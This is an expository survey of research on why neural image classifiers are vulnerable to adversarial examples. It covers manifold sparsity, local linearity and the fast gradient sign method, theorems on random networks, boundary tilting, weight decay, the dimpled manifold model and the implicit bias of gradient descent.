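"Sparse data" can mean too few images along the manifold or no images away from it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, separated the two by training a network to decide whether a curve in an artificial 60 × 60 image crossed itself. A program generated each curve and its correct label, so they could make as many examples as they liked. Each image depends on 100 points along the curve, with two coordinates each, so the manifold has at most 200 of the 3,600 dimensions of pixel space.

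A ResNet-34 trained on 66,355,200 pictures, each shown only once, classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly. Most of its mistakes were on hard cases. About half of the mislabelled pictures were a very small change away from a curve with the other label, compared with 6% of pictures overall. Yet perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 0.15, or less than one brightness step per pixel when spread evenly, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The attack caused errors on easy pictures as well as hard ones, so dense data along the manifold had not eliminated adversarial examples.

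Kindermans and Staats then used two methods to control for the attack moving pictures off the manifold. They first limited the attacker to adjusting the numbers that generate the curve, so that every altered picture still showed a genuine curve, and recomputed the correct label each time. The most effective of nine attack budgets left accuracy at 94.8%. They also trained a network on pictures with added Gaussian noise, which gave it examples around the manifold. This network's accuracy under the original pixel attack was 92.84%. In both tests, the number of errors fell by more than 90%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves that people would also find ambiguous.

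This is the best evidence that the lack of training data off the manifold matters, but noise training also smooths a network, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Random noise also moves inputs off the manifold, yet it causes far fewer errors than an attack of the same length, so leaving the manifold is not enough to cause an error.

The results carry over only partly to photographs. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they doubled the resolution in their own experiment to 120 × 120, which added pixels but no new kinds of curve, the ordinary network became more accurate on unaltered pictures but easier to fool with pixel changes. The noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack with the same strength per pixel as before. The codimension argument predicts the direction of both changes.

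Some adversarial examples do lie on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats recount that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained image generators to approximate the manifolds of standard collections and found adversarial examples among the images the generators could produce. Because a learned manifold is imperfect, Stutz and colleagues repeated the test on data from a known generator. Most adversarial examples then lay off the manifold, and networks with better test accuracy seemed to resist those on it better. Errors on the manifold thus behave much like ordinary test errors, which more data along the manifold should reduce.

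Training on very large collections of natural images has not constrained how networks behave away from the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on a very large dataset to match images with text. Starting from random noise, they adjusted small images until CLIP matched them strongly to "a photo of a cat". These images varied along about 2,650 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural cat images vary along about 10 by the same measure. With larger images, the region matching a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region matching a description of a real scene. The study required a much stronger match than natural photographs usually achieve, so these regions contain extreme cases, and their dimension alone does not show how close they come to natural images.

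Adversarial training adds examples around the manifold, and its results depend on how much data and computation it gets. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to this relationship and also found a limit to how accurately people label the attacked images. Some of the remaining errors are therefore on images that people also mislabel, so they are not peculiar to the network, however much training data it gets.

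## Local linearity and the sum of many small changes

In Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud problem, an attacker made thousands of small errors in a classifier's weights add up. Four years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many small changes to an input can add up to fool a classifier even if its weights contain no errors. They thought networks are vulnerable because networks behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas earlier researchers had guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity.

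### Adding up over pixels

Suppose an attacker may change each of the d values in x by at most ε. As in the two-cloud problem, the best attack on a linear score w·x + b moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any single value is still ε, however large d is, but the total effect grows with d.

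If ε = 8/255 and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the score falls by 0.31 when d = 100 and by 9.6 when d = 3,072. For an image that starts with a score of 5, which is a confidence of 99.3%, the attack leaves the smaller classifier 99.1% confident in the right class but makes the larger one 99.0% confident in the wrong class.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the attacker picks the sign of each change by tossing a coin, the score typically moves by εm√d, which is 0.03 for the smaller classifier and 0.17 for the larger. Choosing the signs deliberately multiplies the effect by √d, which is 10 for the smaller classifier and 55 for the larger. This also explains why training on random noise did little for the MNIST networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their attack caused an error rate of 89.4% in a network trained without noise, and 86.2% and 90.4% in networks trained with two kinds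 of noise.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but it consists largely of linear parts. Its most common nonlinear component, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such components because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If the loss J is close to linear within the perturbation budget, its gradient can take the place of w, and the best attack is a single step:

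x′ = x + ε sign(∇J(x)).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation and is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

In 2014, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, a linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 got 87.15% wrong with ε = 0.1, on images rescaled to give pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

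A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. These early error rates therefore show that one straight step can fool a deep network, but not that an invisible step can.

The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. A perturbation works if it is large enough and points broadly along the gradient, so its direction need not be exact. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, their gradients will point in similar directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3%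 when the model that also erred was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. In another test, perturbations designed for one of twelve maxout networks produced an error rate of 87.9% when all twelve voted together.

The RBF network was their example of a model nonlinear enough to resist, though its resistance was mostly low confidence. It still mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. They also tried deeper networks with strongly nonlinear units, but those that resisted attack had high error on the training images.

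### The resolution objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out a gap in the argument that small changes add up over many pixels. More pixels increase the effect of the perturbation, but they also increase the scores of natural images, so the perturbation's effect matters only relative to those scores.

Suppose each pixel value in a typical image of a class differs from neutral by an average of 0.05 in the direction that raises the class score. With weights of size 0.1, the image's score is 0.5 when d = 100 and 15.4 when d = 3,072. The attack with ε = 8/255 lowers these scores by 0.31 and 9.6, which is 63% of the score in both cases. For any d, ε must exceed 0.05 to change the label.

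Tanay and Griffin tested this on 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the dimension by 51. At each size, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, these change each pixel by 0.16 and 0.155 respectively, so the higher resolution gave the attacker almost no advantage.

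They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each 100 × 100 image has random static in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the static and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the SVM's boundary, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. A person would no longer be sure of the class either. The input has 10,000 dimensions and the classifier is linear, so high dimension and linearity together are not sufficient for adversarial examples.

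Tanay and Griffin also doubt that attacks on linear digit classifiers explain much about deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool an ImageNet network are faint and look like fine-grained noise. They instead attribute adversarial examples to a decision boundary that tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

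### How gradients grow with image size

The best reply to the resolution objection comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). The original calculation was incomplete because it did not account for weights shrinking as d grows. Networks normally start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale. The attack's effect is then of order ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d, so it grows with the square root of the dimension rather than the dimension itself.

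Under these conditions, a natural image's score does not grow with dimension. If pixel values are centred on zero and typically about 0.5 in size, the score is also typically about 0.5, because the random weights are unrelated to the image and their contributions mostly cancel. With ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score by about 0.25 when d = 100, which is half the typical score, and by about 1.4 when d = 3,072, which is nearly three times the typical score.

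Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. Their theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels. The enlarged images contain no new information and are no harder for a person to classify, and test accuracy was the same at every size. But the networks became easier to fool as the images grew, and the summed size of the loss gradient still rose in proportion to √d after training. Adversarial training weakened this trend and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a brightness step.

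A difference in training could explain why the two enlargement experiments seem to conflict. The weight vector of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of training images, and enlarged digits are smooth, so neighbouring pixels get similar weights. A network, however, starts from random weights. Copied pixels never differ in the training images, so the network can fit the data without removing the random differences between their weights. An attacker can exploit those differences by changing the copies separately. If this is right, higher dimension does harm through directions that the data leave unconstrained, like the unused weights c in the earlier example of sparse data.

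Consistent with this reading, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that loss gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the difference grew with √d. They suggest that networks may tend to return to the gradients they had before training when inputs are away from the training images.

### Theorems for networks with random weights

A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that a step of useful length will change the label, since the gradient could shrink or turn along the way. For networks with random weights, a series of theorems rules this out. The clearest version of the argument is by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has k hidden units and computes

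f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x),

where ψ is the nonlinear function, each w_j is a random vector of length about 1, and each a_j is 1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the label. They scale the input x to have length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1.

1. The output is of order one. Each w_j·x follows a standard bell curve, so every hidden unit gives an output of ordinary size. The random signs make the k outputs partly cancel, leaving a sum of order √k, which the factor 1/√k brings back to order one.
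2. The gradient is also of order one in length. It is a sum of the vectors w_j with random signs and moderate multipliers, divided by √k.
3. The gradient hardly changes nearby. A step of length R changes the input to a typical hidden unit by only about R/√d. For a smooth ψ, the gradient as a whole changes by at most about R/√d as well, apart from logarithmic factors, and this holds in every direction at once.
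4. A step of constant length against the gradient therefore changes f by a constant amount, which is enough to flip its sign. Since x has length √d, the step is only about 1/√d as long as the input.

For example, suppose d = 3,072, the output is 1 and the gradient has a length of 0.7. Flipping the label then takes a step of about 1/0.7, or 1.4, which is 2.6% of the input's length of 55.

A ReLU unit's slope jumps when its input crosses zero, so step 3 needs a different proof. Few units cross zero during a short step, so the gradient of the whole network still changes little. Bubeck and colleagues add that the attacker could use one fixed direction, the sum of all the a_j w_j, for every input to a ReLU network.

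Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem in this series in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof required every layer to be much narrower than the one before. The narrowing keeps enough units active near the input to stop the gradient from vanishing, so an attacker who keeps following the gradient will flip the output's sign. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the narrowing condition with a much weaker one. They also found that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes nearly the same output everywhere, and small changes cannot flip the output's sign.

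Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on network width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, instead of throughout a neighbourhood.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, does not use gradients. His argument is simplest for odd activations, for which ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), so that reversing the input reverses the output. It applies the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position. Half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, and in high dimensions nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. The random first-layer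 weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the original input behaves like a randomly rotated one and very probably has an input of the opposite sign nearby, though the proof does not show how to find it.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel returned to the gradient argument and proved that one step works for convolutional networks too. Their bound depends on the total number of input values, whereas Daniely's general bound depends on the number of channels, c, at each position. In the table, d is the total number of input values:

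| Theorem | Networks covered | Main assumptions | Distance that flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, 2020 | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth; each layer much narrower than the last | About ‖x‖/√d, with logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also at least of order d log² d | Order ‖x‖/√d |
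| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected, ReLU | Constant depth; no exponential gap between layer widths | Order ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
| Montanari and Wu, 2022 | Fully connected, general activations | Width grows with d, at any rate | For two layers, ‖x‖/√d times a factor that can grow as slowly as desired |
| Daniely, 2025 | Convolutional | Odd activations and a random first layer; or ReLU, constant depth and enough channels | Order ‖x‖/√c, with a logarithmic factor for ReLU |
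| Daniely and Mehalel, 2026 | Convolutional | Constant depth; smooth activation, which excludes ReLU; channel numbers that do not rise too much between layers | Order ‖x‖/√d, if most input values are not close to zero |

A distance of order ‖x‖/√d is essentially the shortest possible in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a step that long. However, the convolutional theorems fit real image networks poorly. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem and Daniely's theorem for ReLU networks apply only when the number of input channels grows at least logarithmically with image size, but a colour image has three channels at any resolution. Daniely's theorem for odd activations has no such condition, but the distance it guarantees is short only when there are many channels.

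### From random networks to trained ones

The sign of an untrained network's output has no connection with what an image shows. The theorems prove that a small step changes that sign, but they don't explain how a trained network can classify nearly all natural images correctly yet misclassify images so close to them. They also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients.

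Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity their proof relies on. Experiments suggest it partly does. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, after scaling each digit to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, on a scale where ‖x‖/√d is 1. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the average size of the loss gradient almost completely determined how often attacks succeeded, regardless of the training method. These attacks were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation is likely to be less accurate at that larger size.

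*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes from experiments on trained networks that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. In the experiments, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but neighbouring regions can have almost the same gradient. In random ReLU networks, the input also enters a new region whenever a unit switches on or off, yet the theorems prove that the gradient stays nearly constant over the distance an attacker needs.

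A better test of linearity is how well the gradient predicts where the boundary lies. By that test, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network was linear enough for an attacker to choose a good direction in one step, but not linear enough for the gradient at the image to determine the distance to the boundary.

Near-linearity alone also cannot explain adversarial examples, since adversarial training flattens the boundary while moving it away from the data. A linear score is safe if its slope is small compared with its value at natural images, as in the half-black, half-white problem. A full explanation therefore has to show why ordinary training leaves the slope so large. The theorems that address training directly are still narrow. Montanari and Wu cite one by Vardi and colleagues for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers at most about √d training examples, or 55 for images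 the size of CIFAR-10's.

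## Why training can leave the boundary close to the data

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for why training may leave a network with a steep slope near natural images. Training may never remove the slope the network started with, the slope may help fit the training set, or the optimiser may favour solutions that happen to be steep. These explanations lead to different predictions about which way adversarial perturbations should point and whether penalising large weights should help.

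### Tilting a boundary without changing its answers

Suppose all images of one class sit at (1, 0) and all images of the other at (−1, 0). A boundary through the origin whose normal is at an angle φ to the first axis has weights (cos φ, sin φ). It gives the two classes scores of cos φ and −cos φ, so it separates them perfectly at any angle below 90 degrees. The weight vector has length 1, so the margin is also cos φ. The margin is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees.

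At 89 degrees, the shortest change that moves (1, 0) to the boundary is about (−0.0003, −0.0174). Nearly all of it lies along the second axis, where the classes do not differ. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. The weights c in the earlier sparse-data example tilt a boundary in the same way, over 3,071 axes at once.

Real images vary at least a little in most directions, so the boundary can tilt only so far before it mislabels some of them. If the images above also vary along the second axis with a standard deviation of 0.005, the boundary at 89 degrees mislabels about 0.02% of them, and if the standard deviation is 0.01, it mislabels 4%. In a similar calculation, Tanay and Griffin gave the data a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the labels but cut the boundary's distance from a typical point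 to about a sixth.

The same rule holds for any linear classifier on two classes of equal size. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, measure the tilt from the line that joins the average image of one class, i, to the average image of the other, j. The average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

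where θ is the angle between that line and the boundary's normal. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, except through the distance between the averages.

This shows that a boundary can tilt, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. Suppose the images of one class lie along the first axis between 0.5 and 1.5, those of the other lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and one image at (1, 0.02) has the wrong label. A straight boundary that fits every label has to cross the axis between the two classes and then pass under the mislabelled image, at a height of less than 0.02. It therefore lies within 0.08 of every image on the axis, so a single wrong label removes almost all of the margin for both classes.

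### How a penalty on large weights limits the tilt

An ℓ2 penalty adds the squared weights to the loss, which discourages a learner from using large weights to fit one image. Tanay and Griffin explain the effect through the scale of the scores. A linear classifier's score is the length of its weight vector times the signed distance to the boundary, and an SVM's loss for an image is zero once the score exceeds 1 on the correct side. If the weight vector has length 100, every correctly classified image more than 0.01 from the boundary has zero loss, so training concentrates on the few images still on the wrong side. If the length is 0.01, every image within 100 of the boundary still adds to the loss. Training then lowers the loss by increasing the average distance of the training images from the boundary, even if some remain misclassified.

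In their 2016 experiments on 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin tested seven penalty strengths. The tilt grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty to about 83 degrees with the weakest. By the formula above, this cuts the average distance by a factor of eight. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest test error. With weaker penalties, training error approached zero, test error rose and the weights came to look like random noise.

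They found a larger effect when they replaced 5% of the images in their half-black, half-white problem with pure static. The boundary tilted by only about 3 degrees when they trained with a penalty, but by about 87 degrees without one, when it fitted every static image correctly. Although the classifier trained without a penalty was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were faint and had no recognisable shape, much like those that fool an ImageNet network.

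The penalty works only if it is applied to the weights on the original pixels. Whitening, a common preparation step, rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. A direction in which the pixels vary by 0.001 is stretched a thousandfold, so a weight of 0.1 on the stretched data is equivalent to a weight of 100 on the original pixels. The penalty, however, is calculated from the 0.1. After whitening, the 3-versus-7 classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but its boundary was about 10⁻¹⁸ from the images. Rounding errors had created tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and whitening had magnified them.

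In 2018, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet on MNIST with two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as an ℓ2 penalty. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. The perturbations needed to fool the network also became larger and easier for a person to interpret, though this comparison used only one example of each digit. Tanay and Griffin report that weight decay seems to help less as models become more nonlinear.

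Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting. Kindermans and Staats' curve experiment counts against this as a general explanation. Their network had little opportunity to overfit because it had nearly unlimited, correctly labelled data, yet tiny perturbations still fooled it.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training tilts the boundary until it runs almost parallel to the data, and that it does so because this makes the task easier. Their model makes three claims:

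1. Natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.
2. A trained network's decision boundary passes very close to this manifold.
3. The network's confidence changes steeply near the manifold, in directions roughly perpendicular to it.

In the dimpled manifold model, natural images can be pictured as dots on a horizontal sheet of paper halfway up a room, with cats and dogs scattered among each other. The decision boundary is a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first. It dips just below each cat and rises just above each dog, so cats are on its upper side and dogs on its lower side. A boundary made of vertical walls would instead have to wind between the dots.

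Training starts from a boundary in some arbitrary position. Suppose it passes well above part of the paper, so that every image there counts as a dog. Gradient descent pushes the boundary down wherever there is a cat and moves it little where there is a dog. Elsewhere the boundary starts too low, and gradient descent pushes it up wherever there is a dog. After many updates, the boundary lies close to the paper, apart from shallow dimples. If the score changes steeply with height, the dimples can be very shallow, and the network can fit one image without changing its answer for nearby images of the other class. An attacker then needs to move a cat only slightly downwards to get the answer "dog".

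Shamir and colleagues use this picture to explain several puzzles. A perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole does not look green, because it points away from the manifold rather than towards pictures of guacamole. Adversarial training reduces accuracy because it requires deeper dimples, with sharper bends between neighbouring images. People resist small perturbations, on this account, because the visual system in effect moves an image back onto the manifold before recognising it.

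"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" tests this account of training on CIFAR-10, relabelled so that a network had to separate even-numbered classes from odd-numbered ones. The average distance from 100 images to the boundary, measured after each pass through the training data, fell during the early passes and then stayed roughly constant. The dimpled manifold model predicts this pattern if the boundary first moves close to the images and then forms dimples around them.

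### Are the perturbations unusually perpendicular?

Shamir and colleagues call the first claim essentially common knowledge and point out that the second restates the fact that nearly every image has an adversarial example close by. The third is more informative, but almost any direction in pixel space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. A random vector in n dimensions is typically √(n/k) times as long as its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, so adversarial perturbations support the claim that training favors perpendicular directions only if their ratio is larger than that.

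Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into k numbers and then reconstruct it. They projected adversarial perturbations onto the directions in which the reconstruction could vary. In a separate test, they restricted the attack to those directions and compared the distance it needed with that of an unrestricted attack. If the boundary were flat and the subspace randomly oriented, the restricted attack would have to move the image about √(n/k) times as far, by the same argument as for attacks within random subspaces.

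| Images | Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | Distance for on-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | Both ratios for a random subspace, √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 5.59 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, two classes | 5.5 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular to the data manifold than random directions, and only slightly. They made an angle of about 80 degrees with their on-manifold part, compared with 78 degrees for a random direction. For MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lay closer to the manifold than random directions. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already separate its digits well.

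They also found that the on-manifold part of a perturbation had 8%, 4% and 2% of the whole perturbation's effect on the scores. If the score is roughly linear and the perturbation follows its gradient, this share should be about the square of the length ratio, which predicts 7%, 3% and 3%. These results therefore add little to the length ratios.

The reconstruction errors were also larger than the adversarial perturbations. Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, but their mean squared error implies a distance of about 0.55. Even the smaller distance exceeds the average adversarial perturbation of 0.30, so the local direction of the true manifold could differ from the one they used.

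The strongest support comes from artificial images whose manifold is known exactly. Shamir and colleagues divided a 128-dimensional cube into two classes with a flat boundary and used a formula to turn each point into an image of 3,072 values. For two formulas that bent the cube, the first attack step was 33 and 18 times as long as its on-manifold part, compared with the 4.9 expected by chance. For a linear formula the ratio was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely within the data's subspace. They had expected this because a flat boundary within a flat manifold already solves the task, so dimples would bring no benefit.

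Measurements of other networks fit the model less well. The model predicts that all images lie at similar distances from the boundary, because the boundary runs parallel to the manifold. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network, the distances found for two images differed by a factor of twelve, though that network did not take pixels as input. And if each of the nine boundaries between a CIFAR-10 image's class and the others were a nearly flat sheet, an attacker would find at most nine independent directions in which a small change crosses a boundary, but Paiton and colleagues found 50. The boundary must therefore bend or have more sheets, which the model leaves out.

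### Starting weights that training never changes

In the dimpled manifold model, training builds a steep slope away from the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that a steep slope can also remain because training never changes it. They consider a network with m hidden ReLU units, random starting weights and training inputs that all lie in a linear subspace P of codimension q.

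1. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, by the chain rule. Every training input lies in P, so every update does too.
2. The part of the weights perpendicular to P therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, however long training lasts and however many examples it uses.
3. Each starting weight has variance 1/d, so the perpendicular part of a unit's weights has a squared length of about q/d.
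4. At a given input, some number k of the m units are active. The network adds up their outputs with random signs, each divided by √m. The perpendicular part of its gradient therefore has a length of about √(kq/(md)).

The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the perpendicular gradient has a length of at least √(kq/(2md)). Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay entirely within those directions, q would be 2,856 out of 3,072. With half the units active, the perpendicular gradient would have a length of about 0.68, close to the 0.7 in the earlier example of an untrained network. For an image with an output of 1, a linear estimate puts the boundary about 1.5 away, while the image itself has a length of 55 at this scale.

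A large gradient need not persist over that distance, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation exists. They add up the perpendicular starting weights of all units that push the score down and subtract those of all units that push it up. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so moving in the resulting direction raises the input to every unit that pushes the score down and lowers the input to every unit that pushes it up. The same direction therefore works for every input in P of one class, and its reverse works for the other class. If the codimension is a fixed fraction of the input dimension and the number of active units is a fixed fraction of all units, the length needed is at most a constant times the network's output. The logistic loss has almost no gradient once an output is large, so outputs stay moderate at least for the images where they are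 smallest.

This second theorem is far from covering networks and images of practical size. It requires q to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units when d is 3,072. The guaranteed length also includes a constant of about 11, so it is small compared with the image only in much higher dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute the limit on units to their proof technique, and the gradient theorem has no such limit.

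Natural images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace either. The remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance lies in the other directions, so training does update the weights there, though only weakly. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Their result fits the enlarged images of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues better, because copying pixels does confine images to a flat subspace. However, the networks Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used were convolutional.

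The same reasoning explains why the boundary of Tanay and Griffin's SVM never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all. The SVM's weights are a sum of training images, with no random initial component.

One direct remedy is to use smaller starting weights, because the perpendicular gradient is proportional to their size. Another is an ℓ2 penalty. With step size η, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at every update, and training on the data does not restore them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 78,000 updates shrink them to 2% of their starting size.

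Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for attacks perpendicular to the data and for unrestricted attacks, but barely changed it for attacks within the data's subspace.

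Weight decay may also reconcile the theorem with the linear experiment of Shamir and colleagues, where attack steps had almost no perpendicular part. For their two-layer network trained on artificial data, they list a step size of 0.02, a weight decay of 0.01 and 200 passes through the data. At 100 updates per pass, these settings would shrink untouched weights to about 2% of their starting size, close to the 1.4% perpendicular part implied by their ratio of 1.0001. If they used the same settings for the curved manifolds, the leftover weights should have decayed there too, yet the attack steps were almost entirely perpendicular. Training must then have built or maintained the slope in those cases, as the dimpled manifold model claims.

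### Gradient descent and averages

In another line of work, the training data determine the perturbation. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. They prove that a robust network exists for such data, but that gradient descent with very small steps converges to non-robust ones.

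Suppose a training set has 1,024 images with 3,072 values each, half in each class, and the images all have length √3072 (about 55) and are exactly at right angles to one another. The robust network has one hidden unit per image, with a threshold that makes the unit output zero for every other image, so a small change to an image affects only one unit much. By the paper's theorem, changing the network's label for any of these images takes a perturbation longer than √3072/4, or about 13.9.

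A much simpler network fits the same data with two units, one for each class. Each unit's weights are the sum of its class's images divided by 3,072. The network gives every positive image a score of 1 and every negative image a score of −1. An attacker can move a positive image in the direction of the sum of all negative images minus the sum of all positive ones. Every training image contributes a little to the resulting change in score. A step of length t lowers the positive unit's output by 0.29t and raises the negative unit's by the same amount, so the label flips at t = 1.73.

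Gradient descent favours small weights, and the simple two-unit network has much smaller weights than the robust one. With weights balanced between the layers, half the sum of squared parameters is about 0.8 for the two-unit network and about 1,000 for the robust one. Once a network of this kind labels all its training data correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a solution of the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that every solution of those conditions is non-robust, whatever the number of units or the starting weights. When both classes are well represented among the m training images, a perturbation of order √(d/m) along the difference between the two class sums changes the label of every training image.

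For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve a score of 1 also give the largest margin in pixel space. A network's score depends on its weights in a more complicated way, and making the weights smaller can bring the boundary closer to the images.

The theorem covers only small or unusual datasets. Even when all the examples are exactly at right angles, there can be at most about d/3 of them. Random vectors are only approximately at right angles, and with 3,072 values the condition allows about eight of them. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger datasets if few enough examples have exactly the smallest score. But Melamed and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on random points from a sphere in which over 90% of the examples had that score, so the extension would not cover a large dataset of that kind. Vardi and colleagues do report that the same perturbation changed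 almost all labels in experiments with more examples than dimensions.

Later work considers clusters of examples instead of single examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that when the clusters' centres are nearly at right angles to each other, gradient descent finds two-layer networks that generalise well but are easy to fool, even though robust networks exist. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, trace the weakness to hidden units whose weights average the centres of several clusters. In their setting, training a network to identify each example's cluster, instead of only its class, makes the network robust.

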